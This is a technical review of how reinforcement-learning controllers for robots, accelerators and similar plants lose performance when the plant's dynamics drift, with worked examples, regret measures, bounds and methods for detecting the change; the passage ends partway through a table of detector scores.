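# Deep reinforcement learning controllers under drifting dynamics: degradation, detection and recovery

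## Learned controllers and plants that change

A controller, such as a thermostat or cruise control, is a device or program that measures a physical or computer system, called the plant, and sends it commands. Engineers traditionally derive a controller from equations that describe the plant. In reinforcement learning, a program finds one by trial and error. It issues commands, receives a numerical score for the result, and adjusts its rule for choosing commands until the scores are high. This rule is called the policy, and in deep reinforcement learning it is held in a neural network. Training fits the policy to the plant as it was during training, so a policy that worked well can stop working when the plant wears, warms up, carries a different load or has parts moved during maintenance.

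The task is usually modelled as a Markov decision process, which has a set of states, a set of actions, a transition rule that gives the probability of each next state, a reward for each step, and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action. If the sensors show only part of the state, the process is partially observable. The policy maps states to actions, and training aims to find the policy with the highest expected return, which is the sum of future rewards with a reward k steps ahead multiplied by γ to the power k. With γ at 0.99, a reward 100 steps away counts for about 37 per cent of an immediate one. Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, notes that control engineers use different terms for the same set-up. They call the environment the "plant" and the agent the "controller", and they minimise costs instead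 of maximising rewards.

For example, Saxena, Williams and colleagues (2025), in *Improved Robustness of Deep Reinforcement Learning for Control of Time-Varying Systems*, simulated the first 12 metres of the linear particle accelerator at Los Alamos. The state consists of 16,000 numbers, which give the size of the beam and the slope of its edge, horizontally and vertically, at 4,000 points along the line. The action is a setting for each of 22 focusing magnets. The reward lies between 0 and 1 and falls when the beam spreads too far or reaches the end of the line in the wrong shape. The physics of charged particles in magnetic fields determines the transition rule, or dynamics.

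### Training a policy

Many learned controllers come from actor-critic methods, which train two networks together. *Continuous control with deep reinforcement learning* (Lillicrap, Hunt and colleagues, 2015) introduced a standard one, deep deterministic policy gradient (DDPG), for continuous actions such as torques. The actor μ is the policy. The critic Q estimates the return from taking action a in state s and following the actor's policy from then on. For each recorded step from state s to next state s′ with reward r, the algorithm computes a target, y = r + γQ′(s′, μ′(s′)), and adjusts the critic to reduce the squared difference between Q(s, a) and y. It then adjusts the actor's weights to raise the critic's estimate. Q′ and μ′ are slowly updated copies of the two networks, which keep the target from changing abruptly. Random noise added to the actions during training lets the algorithm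 try commands the actor would not otherwise produce. The procedure uses no equation of the plant, so the dynamics enter only through the recorded next states.

Those records are stored in a replay buffer. Each entry holds a state, an action, a reward and the next state. Once the buffer is full, new entries replace the oldest. Each training step draws a small random batch from the buffer. According to Murphy, this lets the algorithm use each piece of experience many times, and it steadies training because a random batch is less repetitive than a run of consecutive steps. Saxena and colleagues used a buffer of one million steps and batches of 128. If the plant changes while the buffer is filling, the batches mix data from the old and new dynamics. The entries have no timestamps, so DDPG trains on them as if they all came from the same dynamics.

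DDPG can use old records because it is an off-policy method, which can learn from actions that other policies chose, including its own earlier versions. An on-policy method can learn only from what the current policy has just done. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning in Time-Varying Systems* (Hamadanian, Schwarzkopf and colleagues, 2022) describes the on-policy routine as running the policy, collecting enough samples, making one update and throwing the samples away. This takes a great deal of interaction with the plant, and it makes the policy prone to losing old skills because the old data are gone. Off-policy methods need less interaction but are less stable and more sensitive to their settings. Murphy traces the instability to the combination of neural networks, off-policy data and targets that the critic builds from its own estimates, all of which DDPG uses. The slow copies are meant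 to limit this instability, and Lillicrap and colleagues found that learning without them was very poor in many of their tasks.

The methods described so far are model-free. Model-based reinforcement learning first fits a model of the dynamics to the recorded data, then uses the model's predictions to plan actions or train a policy. Its main advantage is that it needs fewer trials on the real machine, because a program can practise on the model many times for each real trial. Some versions also estimate how uncertain the model is. Iten, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning for Control under Time-Varying Dynamics*, use that estimate as an extra reward, which steers the controller towards conditions that the model predicts badly. An explicit model is also useful when the plant changes, because its predictions can be checked against what the plant does next. However,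 the model can go out of date because it is fitted to past data.

A policy could keep learning throughout its working life, but operators often freeze it, meaning that they stop updating its weights. At run time Saxena and colleagues use only the actor and switch off the exploration noise, so that the policy stays as they tested it. Hamadanian and colleagues describe the hazards of continuing to learn. A program that is still learning has to try bad actions as well as good ones, and on a live system the bad ones have real consequences. In one of their examples, a web service sends slow requests a second time, to another server. When a policy learned on a simulation of this service without safeguards, the delays of the slowest requests rose sharply and could grow without limit. Training on new conditions can also erase what the network learned about old ones. Freezing avoids these hazards,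 but the policy stays fitted to the plant as it was during training.

### What counts as drift

Here, drift means any change in the dynamics over time. Iten and colleagues write the next state as fₙ(x, u) + w, where x is the state, u is the action, n counts the episodes (separate runs of the task) and w is random noise. In this form, drift is a change in f from one episode to the next. The noise also varies from step to step, but its distribution stays the same, so a policy can allow for it without later adjustment. For example, electrical jitter in a motor's current is noise, while a loss of torque that grows each month is drift.

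*Towards Continual Reinforcement Learning* (Khetarpal, Riemer and colleagues, 2020) lists the forms of drift that researchers commonly assume. Under gradual drift, the dynamics change by at most a constant times the elapsed time. Under abrupt drift, the dynamics stay fixed until a change point, then switch to another fixed rule. Drift can also be cyclic. A taxi-dispatching program, for example, faces the morning rush, midday and the evening rush every day, so what it learned yesterday morning is useful this morning. Real plants do not always fit one form. Hamadanian and colleagues studied request traffic from a large web company's production cluster and found stretches of smooth change, sudden jumps, and stretches with no discernible pattern.

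A weakening motor is the standard example of gradual drift. Iten and colleagues reproduced it in simulated robots by lowering the maximum permitted motor command exponentially from its original value towards a floor, at a rate set by a constant. They did the same to the throttle of a real radio-controlled car.

Moving a magnet also changes the dynamics, even if every magnet still works. The beam travels a different distance before the next focusing field, so the old settings no longer produce the old beam. Maintenance could shift a magnet all at once, but Saxena and colleagues simulated a gradual change. They widened the gap between two magnets from 176 to 326 millimetres over 100 steps, held it there for 100 steps, and narrowed it again over the next 100. Meanwhile, they varied the strength of two magnets in a 100-step cycle, so their test combines gradual and cyclic drift.

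It also matters whether the controller causes the change. Khetarpal and colleagues call a change passive if it does not depend on the actions taken, and active if it does. Summer heat in an accelerator hall is a passive change. Wear is at least partly active, since a policy that drives a motor hard will usually wear it out sooner, so identical machines run by different policies can come to behave differently.

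Two other kinds of change are easy to confuse with drift, and the first is a change of goal. In a second experiment, Saxena and colleagues trained a policy to push a block towards stationary targets with a simulated robot arm, then tested it with a target that moved round a circle of 10 cm radius every 200 steps. The policy had difficulty, but only the rewarded location had changed, not the physics of the arm, block or table. The experiment is therefore good evidence about unfamiliar conditions in general, but little evidence about worn or altered machinery.

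The other is a change in the sensors. Suppose a joint-angle sensor slips and reads two degrees too high. The joint behaves exactly as before, and the right remedy is to recalibrate the sensor. But it can be hard to tell from the readings alone that the sensor changed rather than the joint. If each reading is the true state plus an offset b, then the next reading is f(reading − b, u) + b, which in general differs from f(reading, u), so the dynamics will seem to have changed to anyone who fits a model to the readings. The two expressions are equal only if the plant behaves the same at every position, as a carriage on a level frictionless track does. In that case the offset doesn't affect the measured dynamics, but it makes the carriage stop in the wrong place.

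### Three yardsticks for lost performance

The simplest way to judge a controller on a changed plant is to compare its reward with its own past reward. A second is to compare the reward with a fixed threshold, such as a safety limit or a contractual minimum. Researchers who study changing plants mostly use a third, dynamic regret, which compares the controller with the best policy for the plant as it is at each moment. In the notation of Iten and colleagues, J(π, f) is the expected return of policy π under dynamics f. If πₙ is the policy in use in episode n and π°ₙ is the best policy for that episode's dynamics, then

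dynamic regret = Σₙ [ J(π°ₙ, fₙ) − J(πₙ, fₙ) ].

Static regret, the older measure, compares the learner with one fixed policy over the whole period, which is a poor standard when the best policy keeps changing. The guarantees for dynamic regret depend on a variation budget, an upper limit on how much the dynamics change in total.

Different measures of degradation can give very different results for the same controller. Suppose a motor must move a carriage one metre along a frictionless track, from rest to rest, and the reward is minus the time taken. At full strength, the motor can accelerate or brake the carriage at 4 metres per second squared. The fastest policy is full power to the midpoint and full braking after it, which takes 1.00 second. If the motor falls to half strength, the same policy takes 1.41 seconds. This is 41 per cent slower than before and exceeds a production line's limit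 of 1.2 seconds. The policy's dynamic regret is still zero, though, because no other policy would be faster with the weakened motor. Retraining therefore would not help, and the line needs a new motor to meet its limit.

The opposite case is easier to miss. Technicians fit a motor twice as strong as the original, but the policy holds the carriage to the speeds it learned on the old one. The move still takes 1.00 second, so performance has not dropped and the limit is met. The best policy would now need only 0.71 seconds, so regret builds up at 0.29 seconds a move, or nearly five minutes over a thousand moves. Retraining would be worthwhile here, but neither of the simpler measures shows a need for it.

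Both cases follow from one identity: the fall in a controller's reward equals the fall in the best achievable reward plus the rise in the controller's regret per episode. The first term comes from the plant, and no learning method can recover it. A better policy can reduce only the second. Most real cases involve both. In Iten and colleagues' parking task, the best manoeuvre for a car at full throttle was to slide into the space, but as the throttle weakened, the best manoeuvre became ordinary parking. The weaker car was bound to lose some reward under any policy, and a policy that kept trying to slide would lose more than necessary.

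Dynamic regret is difficult to use because it requires knowing the best achievable reward. For their simulated robots, Iten and colleagues estimated this by training a separate policy at each of a series of fixed motor strengths until it stopped improving. This is hard to do on a working machine, and for the real car they reported return instead. The reference can also fall short of the true optimum. Lillicrap and colleagues scored DDPG against a planner with full access to the simulated physics, and on some tasks the learned policies beat it. If the reference is below the optimum, a controller's calculated regret is too low and can be negative.

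In *Reinforcement Learning for Non-Stationary Markov Decision Processes*, Cheung, Simchi-Levi and Zhu (2020) measure regret against a benchmark that sums, over every moment, the best long-run average reward the plant would allow if it stayed as it was at that moment. They point out that this sum generally differs from the most that any policy could earn on the plant as it actually changes, so zero regret is not always the right target, even for a perfect controller.

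## Why a fixed policy loses performance

A frozen policy keeps giving the same command in the same state. After the dynamics drift, that command moves the plant to a different state than it did in training. The performance loss can be limited to this effect, but it can also grow, because the plant may reach states that training never covered, where the network's commands are extrapolations. Bad commands in those states push the plant even further from the states it was trained on.

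### From a wrong movement to unfamiliar states

When a motor weakens, its joint carries out only part of each command. *Joint-Health-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Robust Robot Control Under Actuator Degradation* (Zhang, Wang and Zuo, 2026) models this by multiplying each joint's command by a health value between 0 and 1, so a joint with a health of 0.6 carries out 60 per cent of its command. An ordinary policy has no input for the health value, so it commands a worn joint as if it were new.

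Sometimes this first step is enough to make the task fail. Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *RoboAda*, put a hidden load of 35 newtons on a simulated robot arm that was carrying a box of cream cheese to a basket. The frozen policy planned the same motion and sent the same commands as before, and the box fell short of the basket. Across eleven physical changes, five frozen policies succeeded in 27.8 per cent of attempts on average. Correcting only the commands and leaving the plans unchanged raised this to 62.9 per cent, which supports their view that the plan is usually still right after such a change. However, their tasks use an arm on a fixed base, which can miss its target without losing its balance.

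A walking robot has less margin for error. If a weak leg does not swing far enough, the foot lands in the wrong place, and the body may enter the next stride in a posture that never occurred in training. The network has to extrapolate from its training data to respond to that posture, and its command may be wrong even for a robot whose dynamics had not changed.

*The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (2025) shows mathematically that when a policy copies an expert from recorded demonstrations, small errors in the copy can grow exponentially with the length of the run, even if the plant is stable both by itself and under the expert's control. If the plant may be unstable, no method that learns only from recordings can rule out this growth. The theorem is about a faulty policy on an unchanged plant, but when the dynamics drift, a correct command has a changed effect,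 which disturbs the plant in much the same way as a faulty command. How the disturbance develops depends on the stability of the dynamics, which *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) describes as their sensitivity to small disturbances of the state or the input.

### A bound on the lost return

The standard result linking an error in the dynamics to lost return is the simulation lemma. Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, state it for one policy running on two plants. Suppose that the plants have the same rewards, between 0 and 1 per step, and differ only in their transition probabilities. For each state, add up the absolute differences between the two plants' probabilities over all possible next states, and let ε be the largest such total. If V and V̂ are the policy's expected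 returns on the two plants from the same starting state, then

|V − V̂| ≤ γε / (2(1 − γ)²).

For a run of H steps without discounting, the bound is εH(H − 1)/4.

With a finite horizon H, the bound grows quadratically because a longer run has more chances to diverge and more reward to lose each time. At each step, at most ε/2 of the probability goes to different next states. A run that diverges at the first step can lose up to H − 1 later rewards, one that diverges at the second can lose up to H − 2, and so on. These losses add up to H(H − 1)/2, and multiplying by ε/2 gives the bound. With discounting, 1/(1 − γ) replaces H as the effective horizon. *A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2022) cites this quadratic growth as the reason some researchers limit a learned model's predictions to fewer than ten steps ahead.

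With γ at 0.99, the effective horizon is 100 steps and the largest possible return is 100. An ε of 0.01 then allows a loss of 49.5, although the change redirects at most one step in 200. At an ε of 0.1 the bound is 495, which is more than there is to lose. Lobel and Parr trace the excess to the usual proof, which counts probability that has already gone astray as if it could go astray again. Their corrected bound for unchanged rewards is

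1/(1 − γ) − 1/(1 − γ(1 − ε/2)),

which gives 33.1 and 83.2 in the two cases. They also construct a pair of plants that reaches it exactly. One state pays 1 per step, another pays nothing and has no exit, and the change adds a probability of ε/2 per step of dropping from the first into the second. A walking robot that cannot get up after a fall is in a similar position. So the loss grows with the square of the horizon while the error is small, and levels off once little reward remains to be lost.

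The inequality follows from an exact identity given in *MoMA* (2024). The difference in return equals γ/(1 − γ) times the average one-step difference in expected future return, over the states and actions that the policy visits on one of the plants. If that plant is the changed one, a change in states the policy never reaches there does not affect the return. A change can also increase the return. In *Multi-Horizon Future Discovery for Physics-Informed Exploration* (2026), one frozen policy for a simulated running cheetah achieved more than its original return when the mass was 1.5 times as large.

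The lemma bounds how far a policy's reward can fall when the plant changes. Lobel and Parr show that if a policy was optimal on the old plant, its regret on the new plant is at most twice that bound.

For machines with little random noise, ε is a poor measure. Suppose the same command moves a carriage to 1.00 metre on the old plant and 1.01 metres on the new one, with no noise in either. The two plants then have no next state in common, so ε takes its maximum value of 2, and even the corrected bound allows the loss of every reward after the first. In practice, the next command might correct the extra centimetre, depending on how the policy and the plant interact.

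### A worked example

Let x be a plant's distance from its target, and let the plant follow

x(t+1) = 1.1x(t) + b·u(t).

In the plant x(t+1) = 1.1x(t) + b·u(t), the error x grows by 10 per cent a step without control. The actuator strength b was 1 during training, and the trained policy is u(t) = −0.9x(t). Under this policy, x(t+1) = (1.1 − 0.9b)·x(t), so each step multiplies the error by the closed-loop factor c = 1.1 − 0.9b. Starting from x = 1, the squared errors sum to 1/(1 − c²) if c lies between −1 and 1; otherwise the sum diverges.

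| Actuator strength b | Closed-loop factor | Error after 10 steps | Summed squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.0000001 | 1.04 |
| 0.5 | 0.65 | 0.013 | 1.73 |
| 0.2 | 0.92 | 0.43 | 6.5 |
| 0.1 | 1.01 | 1.10 | unbounded |

Losing the first half of the actuator's strength raises the cost only slightly. The policy keeps the plant stable until b falls to 1/9 (about 0.111), but the cost rises steeply just before that point, reaching 63 at b = 0.12. Even steady wear therefore degrades performance slowly at first and then abruptly. The plant also becomes unstable above b = 2.33, where the policy overcorrects and the error changes sign and grows at every step.

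With unlimited commands, all of this extra cost is regret, because the command u = −1.1x/b would bring any of these plants to the target in one step, for a total cost of 1. But real actuators have limits. If u must stay between −1 and 1, then at b = 0.1 the strongest command only holds the plant at x = 1 (1.1 − 0.1 = 1.0), so no controller could bring it back to the target from there.

The formula u = −0.9x also gives a sensible command at any distance, which a neural network might not. Suppose training covered only errors up to 1, and the network's output stays at 0.9 in size for anything larger. Many networks have a limit like this; the accelerator policy of Saxena and colleagues ends in a function that keeps its commands within a permitted range. Beyond x = 1, the policy reduces the error by 0.9b per step while the plant adds 0.1x, so the error keeps growing once x exceeds 9b. That threshold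 is 9 at full strength, 4.5 at half strength and 1.8 at b = 0.2. If a disturbance moves the plant to x = 2, the plant recovers at half strength but never returns at b = 0.2. Tests that always start from x = 1 would not reveal this, because the plant still settles from there in all three cases.

### When the control direction reverses

If b becomes negative, the policy's corrections push the plant away from the target. At b = −1 the closed-loop factor is 2.0, so an error of 1 grows to 1,024 in ten steps. Stronger corrections make the error grow faster.

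Saxena and colleagues studied a plant whose control direction keeps reversing. It follows

dx/dt = ax + b(t)u, with b(t) = b₀cos(2πft),

where a and b₀ are positive and f is the number of cycles per unit of time. The reward is exp(−x²), which is highest at x = 0. When b changed slowly, the learned policy reached a high reward for a time and then diverged during the large swings of b. When b changed fast, it diverged as well. The researchers state no values for a, b₀ or f, so the result is qualitative. The task itself was possible, because an adaptive method called extremum seeking reached the target and stayed there in both cases.

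A short calculation shows why the two speeds look different. Under a linear policy u = −kx, the solution is

x(t) = x(0)·exp(at − (kb₀/2πf)·sin(2πft)).

Over a full cycle the sine term returns to zero, so the policy's helpful effect while b is positive exactly cancels its harmful effect while b is negative, and the error grows by a factor of exp(a/f) for any k. When f is low, the sine term becomes large during the cycle, so the error shrinks a great deal before it comes back. At high f the term stays small, and the plant drifts away almost as if it were uncontrolled. A network is not linear, but a smooth one that gives a zero command at the target is almost linear near it.

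Saxena and colleagues attribute the failure under fast drift to the plant leaving the policy's training distribution. In the calculation, the same x also requires opposite commands at different times. A policy that receives only x cannot tell those times apart, even if its training covered the whole range.

*BAPR* (Zhang, Zheng and Zhang, 2026) reports similar evidence from a full-sized network. The experiment reversed three of the six actuators of HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged runner, and changed which three every 250 steps. A policy trained with these reversals for 8.4 million steps using soft actor-critic, a widely used off-policy method, earned an average return of 2,287. A controller that inferred the current reversals from recent movements and flipped its commands to match earned 3,297, and did better in seven of ten training runs. Training with the reversals did not make up for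 the missing information about which actuators were reversed. A wrong sign puts the delivered command off by twice its size, so a reversal does little harm on an idle joint and much more on one that is working hard.

### How much change feedback absorbs

A frozen policy may need no special protection against moderate changes in actuator strength, because feedback corrects errors as they appear. In the worked example, the policy stays stable until the actuator has lost almost nine tenths of its strength.

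*Reinforcement learning for vertical position control on the EXL-50U spherical tokamak* (2026) gives favourable evidence for a fixed policy on a harder plant, where the policy holds a plasma at the right height inside a magnetic confinement device. The policy was trained on a simulation reconstructed from one plasma discharge and tested, without retuning, on that simulation and three others. Each time, it removed the initial offset within about 10 to 19 milliseconds and then followed the commanded path. The controller included an integral term, which adds up past errors and corrects in proportion to the total. If a weak actuator leaves a constant shortfall, the total and the command keep rising until the shortfall is gone. If the actuator were reversed, the same term would build up a push in the wrong direction.

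Hong, Park and Pesaranghader (2026), in *Fast Plasticity Recalibrates a Frozen World Model*, measured how much performance controllers lose when their motor commands are weakened. The controllers consist of several networks, including a learned model of the dynamics, and plan three decisions ahead at each step. The researchers froze all the weights and multiplied every motor command by a gain below 1 in five simulated bodies: a two-legged walker, a one-legged hopper, a running cheetah, an arm that reaches for a target and a swimming fish. The table shows average returns, out of a possible 1,000, for the first four. Each entry for the walker, hopper and cheetah averages 20 runs, and a dash marks a gain that the researchers did not report for that body.

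| Body | Gain 1.0 | 0.85 | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker | 984 | 983 | 960 | 708 | 265 |
| Hopper | 567 | – | 6.7 | 4.6 | – |
| Cheetah | 856 | – | 350 | 236 | – |
| Reaching arm | 981 | – | 974 | 970 | – |

The walker follows the pattern of the worked example. It loses 2.5 per cent of its return when its strength falls by 30 per cent, and 73 per cent when its strength falls by half. At a gain of 0.7, the hopper loses almost all of its return, while the arm's return barely changes. The effect also depends on the kind of change. With 30 per cent more torso mass, the walker's return stays at 985, but the hopper's falls to 243. A safe margin measured on one machine or for one kind of wear is therefore a poor guide to the margin for another.

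Some of these losses are regret and some are unavoidable. Much of the walker's loss was regret, since a small running correction to the model's predictions recovered 56 per cent of it at a gain of 0.6, raising the return from 705 to 861 on a separate set of runs. The hopper's result is harder to interpret. When Hong and colleagues gave its model the true gain of 0.7, the return rose only from 9.7 to 19.9. Either the weakened hopper can no longer hop well, or the other frozen networks are inaccurate in the states it now reaches. Training a controller from scratch at each gain would help distinguish these explanations, but Hong and colleagues did not do so.

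In Zhang and colleagues' joint-health experiments on Cassie, a two-legged robot, a policy trained on the healthy simulated robot earned a return of 3.94 when six to eight of the robot's twelve joints were weak or dead. Another policy, trained with weak or dead joints and given an estimate of each joint's health, earned 40.50 under the same conditions. The damaged robot could therefore still earn about ten times the return that the original policy achieved.

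The loss also depends on how the policy was trained. *PiHand* (2026) compares three policies for a simulated hand that handles objects on a table. When the objects were four times as heavy, the policies lost 11.7, 52.8 and 67.2 per cent of their success rates, although each figure comes from a single training run. The spread was narrower in *Multi-Horizon Future Discovery for Physics-Informed Exploration*, where policies that had explored differently during training lost between 18 and 31 per cent of their return on average when gravity, friction, mass or damping rose by half or doubled.

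On real hardware, even a very small change can reduce a fixed policy's performance. Javed, Modayil and colleagues (2026), in *Physical Atari*, built robots that play video games by moving a joystick while a camera watches the screen. They trained policies on one robot for six hours, then ran them on a second robot of the same design with its own joystick. The policies did worse on all six games, especially where timing had to be exact. In Pong, the paddle moved the right way but kept narrowly missing the ball. The system takes about 165 milliseconds to respond to an image, not counting the time the network needs to choose an action, so the policy has little chance to correct a near miss before the ball has passed.

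## Detecting that the plant has changed

An operator needs to know that the plant has changed before retraining the policy or taking it out of service. Most monitors use one of four signals: a falling reward, unusual observations, the prediction errors of a learned dynamics model, or disagreement within an ensemble of such models. Each signal misses some kinds of change. All four also fluctuate when the plant has not changed, so a monitor needs a rule for deciding when a fluctuation is large enough to raise an alarm.

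### What the four signals respond to

A fall in reward is the most direct signal, since reward measures what the policy is meant to achieve, and detecting the fall requires no model of the plant. However, it appears only after performance has begun to suffer, and some changes never lower the reward. When the motor in the carriage example became twice as strong, the reward stayed the same while the regret grew.

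Rewards are also hard to test statistically. Greenberg and Mannor (2020), in *Detecting Rewards Deterioration in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, recorded 10,000 runs of one fixed policy on HalfCheetah and found that rewards within a run stay correlated for hundreds of steps, while their variance changes as the run goes on. A test on the average reward gives the noisiest steps as much weight as the least noisy. Greenberg and Mannor weight the steps by 1ᵀΣ⁻¹, where Σ is the covariance matrix of the rewards and 1 is a vector of ones. If two steps have independent rewards with standard deviations of 1 and 10, and both rewards fall by 1, their plain sum falls by about 0.2 of its standard deviation. With weights of 1 and 0.01, the sum falls by about one standard deviation, five times as much relative to the noise.

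In a pendulum-balancing task, the averaging test missed even a tripling of the penalty on control effort, whereas the weighted tests detected it in every run, usually within a few episodes. A higher penalty changes the reward formula and not the plant, though, so this result is stronger evidence about the statistics than about drift. Results were mixed when the physics changed. A longer pendulum lowered some rewards but slightly raised the ones with the most weight, and the basic weighted test performed less well. Greenberg and Mannor also built a variant to detect losses confined to part of an episode, and running it in parallel with two conventional tests gave at least reasonable results in every case they tried. Small losses still took a long time to detect. On HalfCheetah, a 10 per cent rise in the control penalty was visible only over a window of 50 episodes, or 50,000 steps.

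A monitor can work without rewards by comparing each observation with those from normal operation. The simplest measure is the Mahalanobis distance, whose square is (x − μ)ᵀΣ⁻¹(x − μ), where x is the observation and μ and Σ are the mean and covariance of the normal ones. It measures deviation in units of the normal spread and allows for correlations between sensors. Another method trains an autoencoder, a network that compresses its input and reconstructs it, and treats a poor reconstruction as a sign of an unfamiliar input. Both methods detect changed dynamics only after the plant reaches states unlike those in normal operation. An arm that drops its box short of the basket may pass only through positions that were common in training, in which case both methods would miss the change.

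Prediction error can reveal a change from the first altered movement, while the state itself still looks normal. A learned model predicts the next state from the current state and action, and the monitor compares the prediction with the observed next state. Danesh and Fern (2021), in *Out-of-Distribution Dynamics Detection*, did this with a recurrent network, which bases its predictions on a history of states. A widely used later version is the probabilistic ensemble dynamics model (PEDM), in which several networks each draw samples of the next state. The score is the distance from the observed state to the nearest sample.

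The size of the prediction error depends on the plant's state. In the worked example of the previous section, a model fitted at full actuator strength predicts that a deviation of x from the target will shrink to 0.2x. At half strength it shrinks only to 0.65x, so the prediction is wrong by 0.45x. That is obvious at x = 1, but at x = 0.01 the discrepancy is 0.0045, which ordinary sensor noise could hide. A policy that holds the plant close to its target therefore makes the change harder to detect until a disturbance pushes the plant away. *Rethinking Out-of-Distribution Detection for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) notes that disturbances correlated over time may have only a minor effect on each transition, so a test of single prediction errors is also likely to miss them.

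Ensemble disagreement is the spread of predictions among several models trained on different random samples of the same data. It tends to be low where data were plentiful and high where data were scarce. The calculation does not use the observed next state. At half actuator strength, every model in the example would still predict 0.2x, so disagreement would stay low even though all the predictions were wrong. Disagreement rises only once the plant reaches unfamiliar states or the policy issues unfamiliar commands, so it is closer to a test of unusual observations than to a test of the dynamics.

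### Changes that normal operation cannot reveal

Some changes leave no trace in any of the four signals. Nguyen and Huynh (2026), in *Diagnose, Recover, Certify*, call a change dormant if the healthy and the changed plant produce exactly the same distribution of trajectories under the current policy. More data from that policy or a better test would not help, because the data contain no information about the change. For example, a joint that the current task never uses can lose most of its strength, and the loss becomes apparent only when a new task needs that joint.

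The remedy is to probe the plant with test commands. Nguyen and Huynh's method tests one actuator at a time, compares each response with those predicted for a healthy and a weakened actuator, and updates the probability that each actuator is at fault. On simulated robots that had a fault, it found the fault in 99.5 per cent of trials for a swimmer, 98.5 per cent for a hopper, 55.5 per cent for a four-legged robot and 16.5 per cent for a humanoid. Raising the limit on probes from two to four increased the detection rate from 20 to 47.5 per cent, but each probe briefly interrupts the machine's task. *DARLING* (2026) makes such interruptions part of the learning algorithm, which runs a forced test at regular intervals and adjusts the interval as it runs.

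### From a signal to an alarm

The cumulative-sum test, or CUSUM, is a standard way to turn a noisy signal into an alarm. Let r(t) be the residual at step t, meaning the signal rescaled so that it has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 on the healthy plant. The test keeps a running total,

g(t) = max(0, g(t−1) + r(t) − k),

and raises an alarm when g exceeds a threshold h. The allowance k makes the total sink back towards zero on a healthy plant, and the maximum stops it from building up credit during quiet periods.

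With k = 0.5, h = 5 and no noise, a change that raises the mean residual to 1.5 makes the total grow by 1 per step and reach the threshold in about 5 steps. At a mean of 0.6, the total grows by only 0.1 per step and takes about 50 steps. Below 0.5, it has no upward trend, so the change causes no systematic alarm however long it lasts. Gradual drift also delays the alarm. If the mean residual climbs from zero by 0.01 per step, nothing accumulates for the first 50 steps, and the total reaches 5 at about step 82.

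The CUSUM allowance, k, comes from a log-likelihood ratio. *Building Real-time Awareness of Out-of-distribution in Trajectory Prediction for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024), which applies CUSUM to errors in predicting how traffic will move, gives the general form of the test. At each step, the test adds the logarithm of the reading's probability under the post-change distribution divided by its probability under the pre-change distribution. For a Gaussian residual r with unit variance whose mean shifts from 0 to 1, this logarithm is r − 0.5. An allowance of 0.5 therefore suits a shift of one standard deviation, and a smaller k suits smaller shifts.

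Noise helps the test detect weak changes sooner, but it also causes false alarms. The table shows the average number of steps before an alarm for k = 0.5 and independent Gaussian noise, calculated with a standard approximation.

| Mean residual | Threshold h = 5 | Threshold h = 15 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (healthy plant) | 940 | 21 million |
| 0.4 | 60 | 1,060 |
| 0.6 | 26 | 114 |
| 1.5 | 6 | 16 |

On a machine that takes 50 control steps a second, the lower threshold would produce a false alarm about every 19 seconds, and the higher one about every five days. With the higher threshold, detecting a large change takes only 10 more steps, but detecting a weak change takes four times as long at a mean of 0.6 and almost eighteen times as long at 0.4.

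These figures hold only if the noise is independent from step to step, and in rewards and many other signals it is not. Correlated noise can push the total over the threshold far more often. Greenberg and Mannor set the threshold without assuming independence. They join whole episodes recorded from the healthy plant in random order, run the test on thousands of steps of the combined record, and repeat this many times. They then choose the threshold at which 5 per cent of the combined records raise an alarm. On new healthy runs, the false-alarm rate stayed close to 5 per cent per 30 or 50 episodes, depending on the task.

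Adams and MacKay (2007), in *Bayesian Online Changepoint Detection*, estimate how long ago the last change happened. Their algorithm keeps a probability for every possible run length, the number of steps since the last change. When a reading arrives, the algorithm multiplies each probability by the likelihood of the reading given the data from that run. It then assigns a fraction H of each result to run length zero and the rest to the run length one step longer, and rescales the new probabilities to add up to 1. The hazard H is the assumed probability of a change at any step, for example 1/250 if changes come every 250 steps on average.

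With a constant hazard H, the probability of a run length of zero is H whatever the latest reading was. A change shows up a few steps later, as probability builds up on short run lengths. If each new reading is three times as likely under a recent change as under the old regime, five readings multiply the odds of a change by 243, which raises odds of 1 to 249 to nearly even. The method gives a probability, whereas CUSUM gives only a yes or no, and it doesn't require the size of the change to be fixed in advance. But Adams and MacKay assume that the readings between two changes are independent draws from one distribution, which doesn't hold under gradual drift because the distribution keeps changing. A change-point detector built on a learned model also failed on the production web traffic that Hamadanian and colleagues studied.

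Detectors are also hard to tune in practice. *Online Change-point Detection for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compared several detectors on groups of agents learning a shared task. Quick detectors could produce many redundant alarms. In one test, only one of three runs triggered a detection, and it came long after the real change.

### How well detectors score

Most comparisons of detectors report the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC). It equals the probability that a randomly chosen score from after the change is higher than a randomly chosen normal score, so 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect separation. Because the AUROC covers all thresholds, it doesn't give a false-alarm rate or a detection delay.

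*DEEDEE* (Aljaafari, Torr and colleagues, 2025) tested how little information a detector needs. For each sensor, DEEDEE calculates two numbers from the last ten readings. The first is their mean, which shifts when the general level changes. The second is s·exp(−d/σ²), where d is the sum of squared differences between the latest reading and the earlier ones, and s and σ are constants. It shifts when the readings become more or less variable. An isolation forest, a set of random decision trees that separate unusual points after few splits, turns the pair into a score, and DEEDEE averages the scores over all sensors. Its predecessor, DEXTER, calculates 794 numbers for each window of readings.

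The tasks were Cartpole (balancing a pole on a moving cart), Reacher (reaching for a target with an arm) and Pusher (pushing an object with an arm). In one group of tests, the researchers added time-correlated noise to the sensor readings or the dynamics. In another, they altered the robot's actions or body mass, or applied an outside force. The table gives the range of AUROCs across the variants of each test.

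| Task and change | DEEDEE | DEXTER | PEDM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cartpole, sensor noise | 0.84–0.96 | 0.81–0.93 | 0.51–0.62 |
| Cartpole, dynamics noise | 0.77–0.87 | 0.73–0.88 | 0.56–0.66 |
| Reacher, sensor noise | 0.77–0.87 | 0.60–0.97 | 0.50–0.87 |
| Reacher, dynamics noise | 0.70–0.87 | 0.51–0.70 | 0.50–0.55 |
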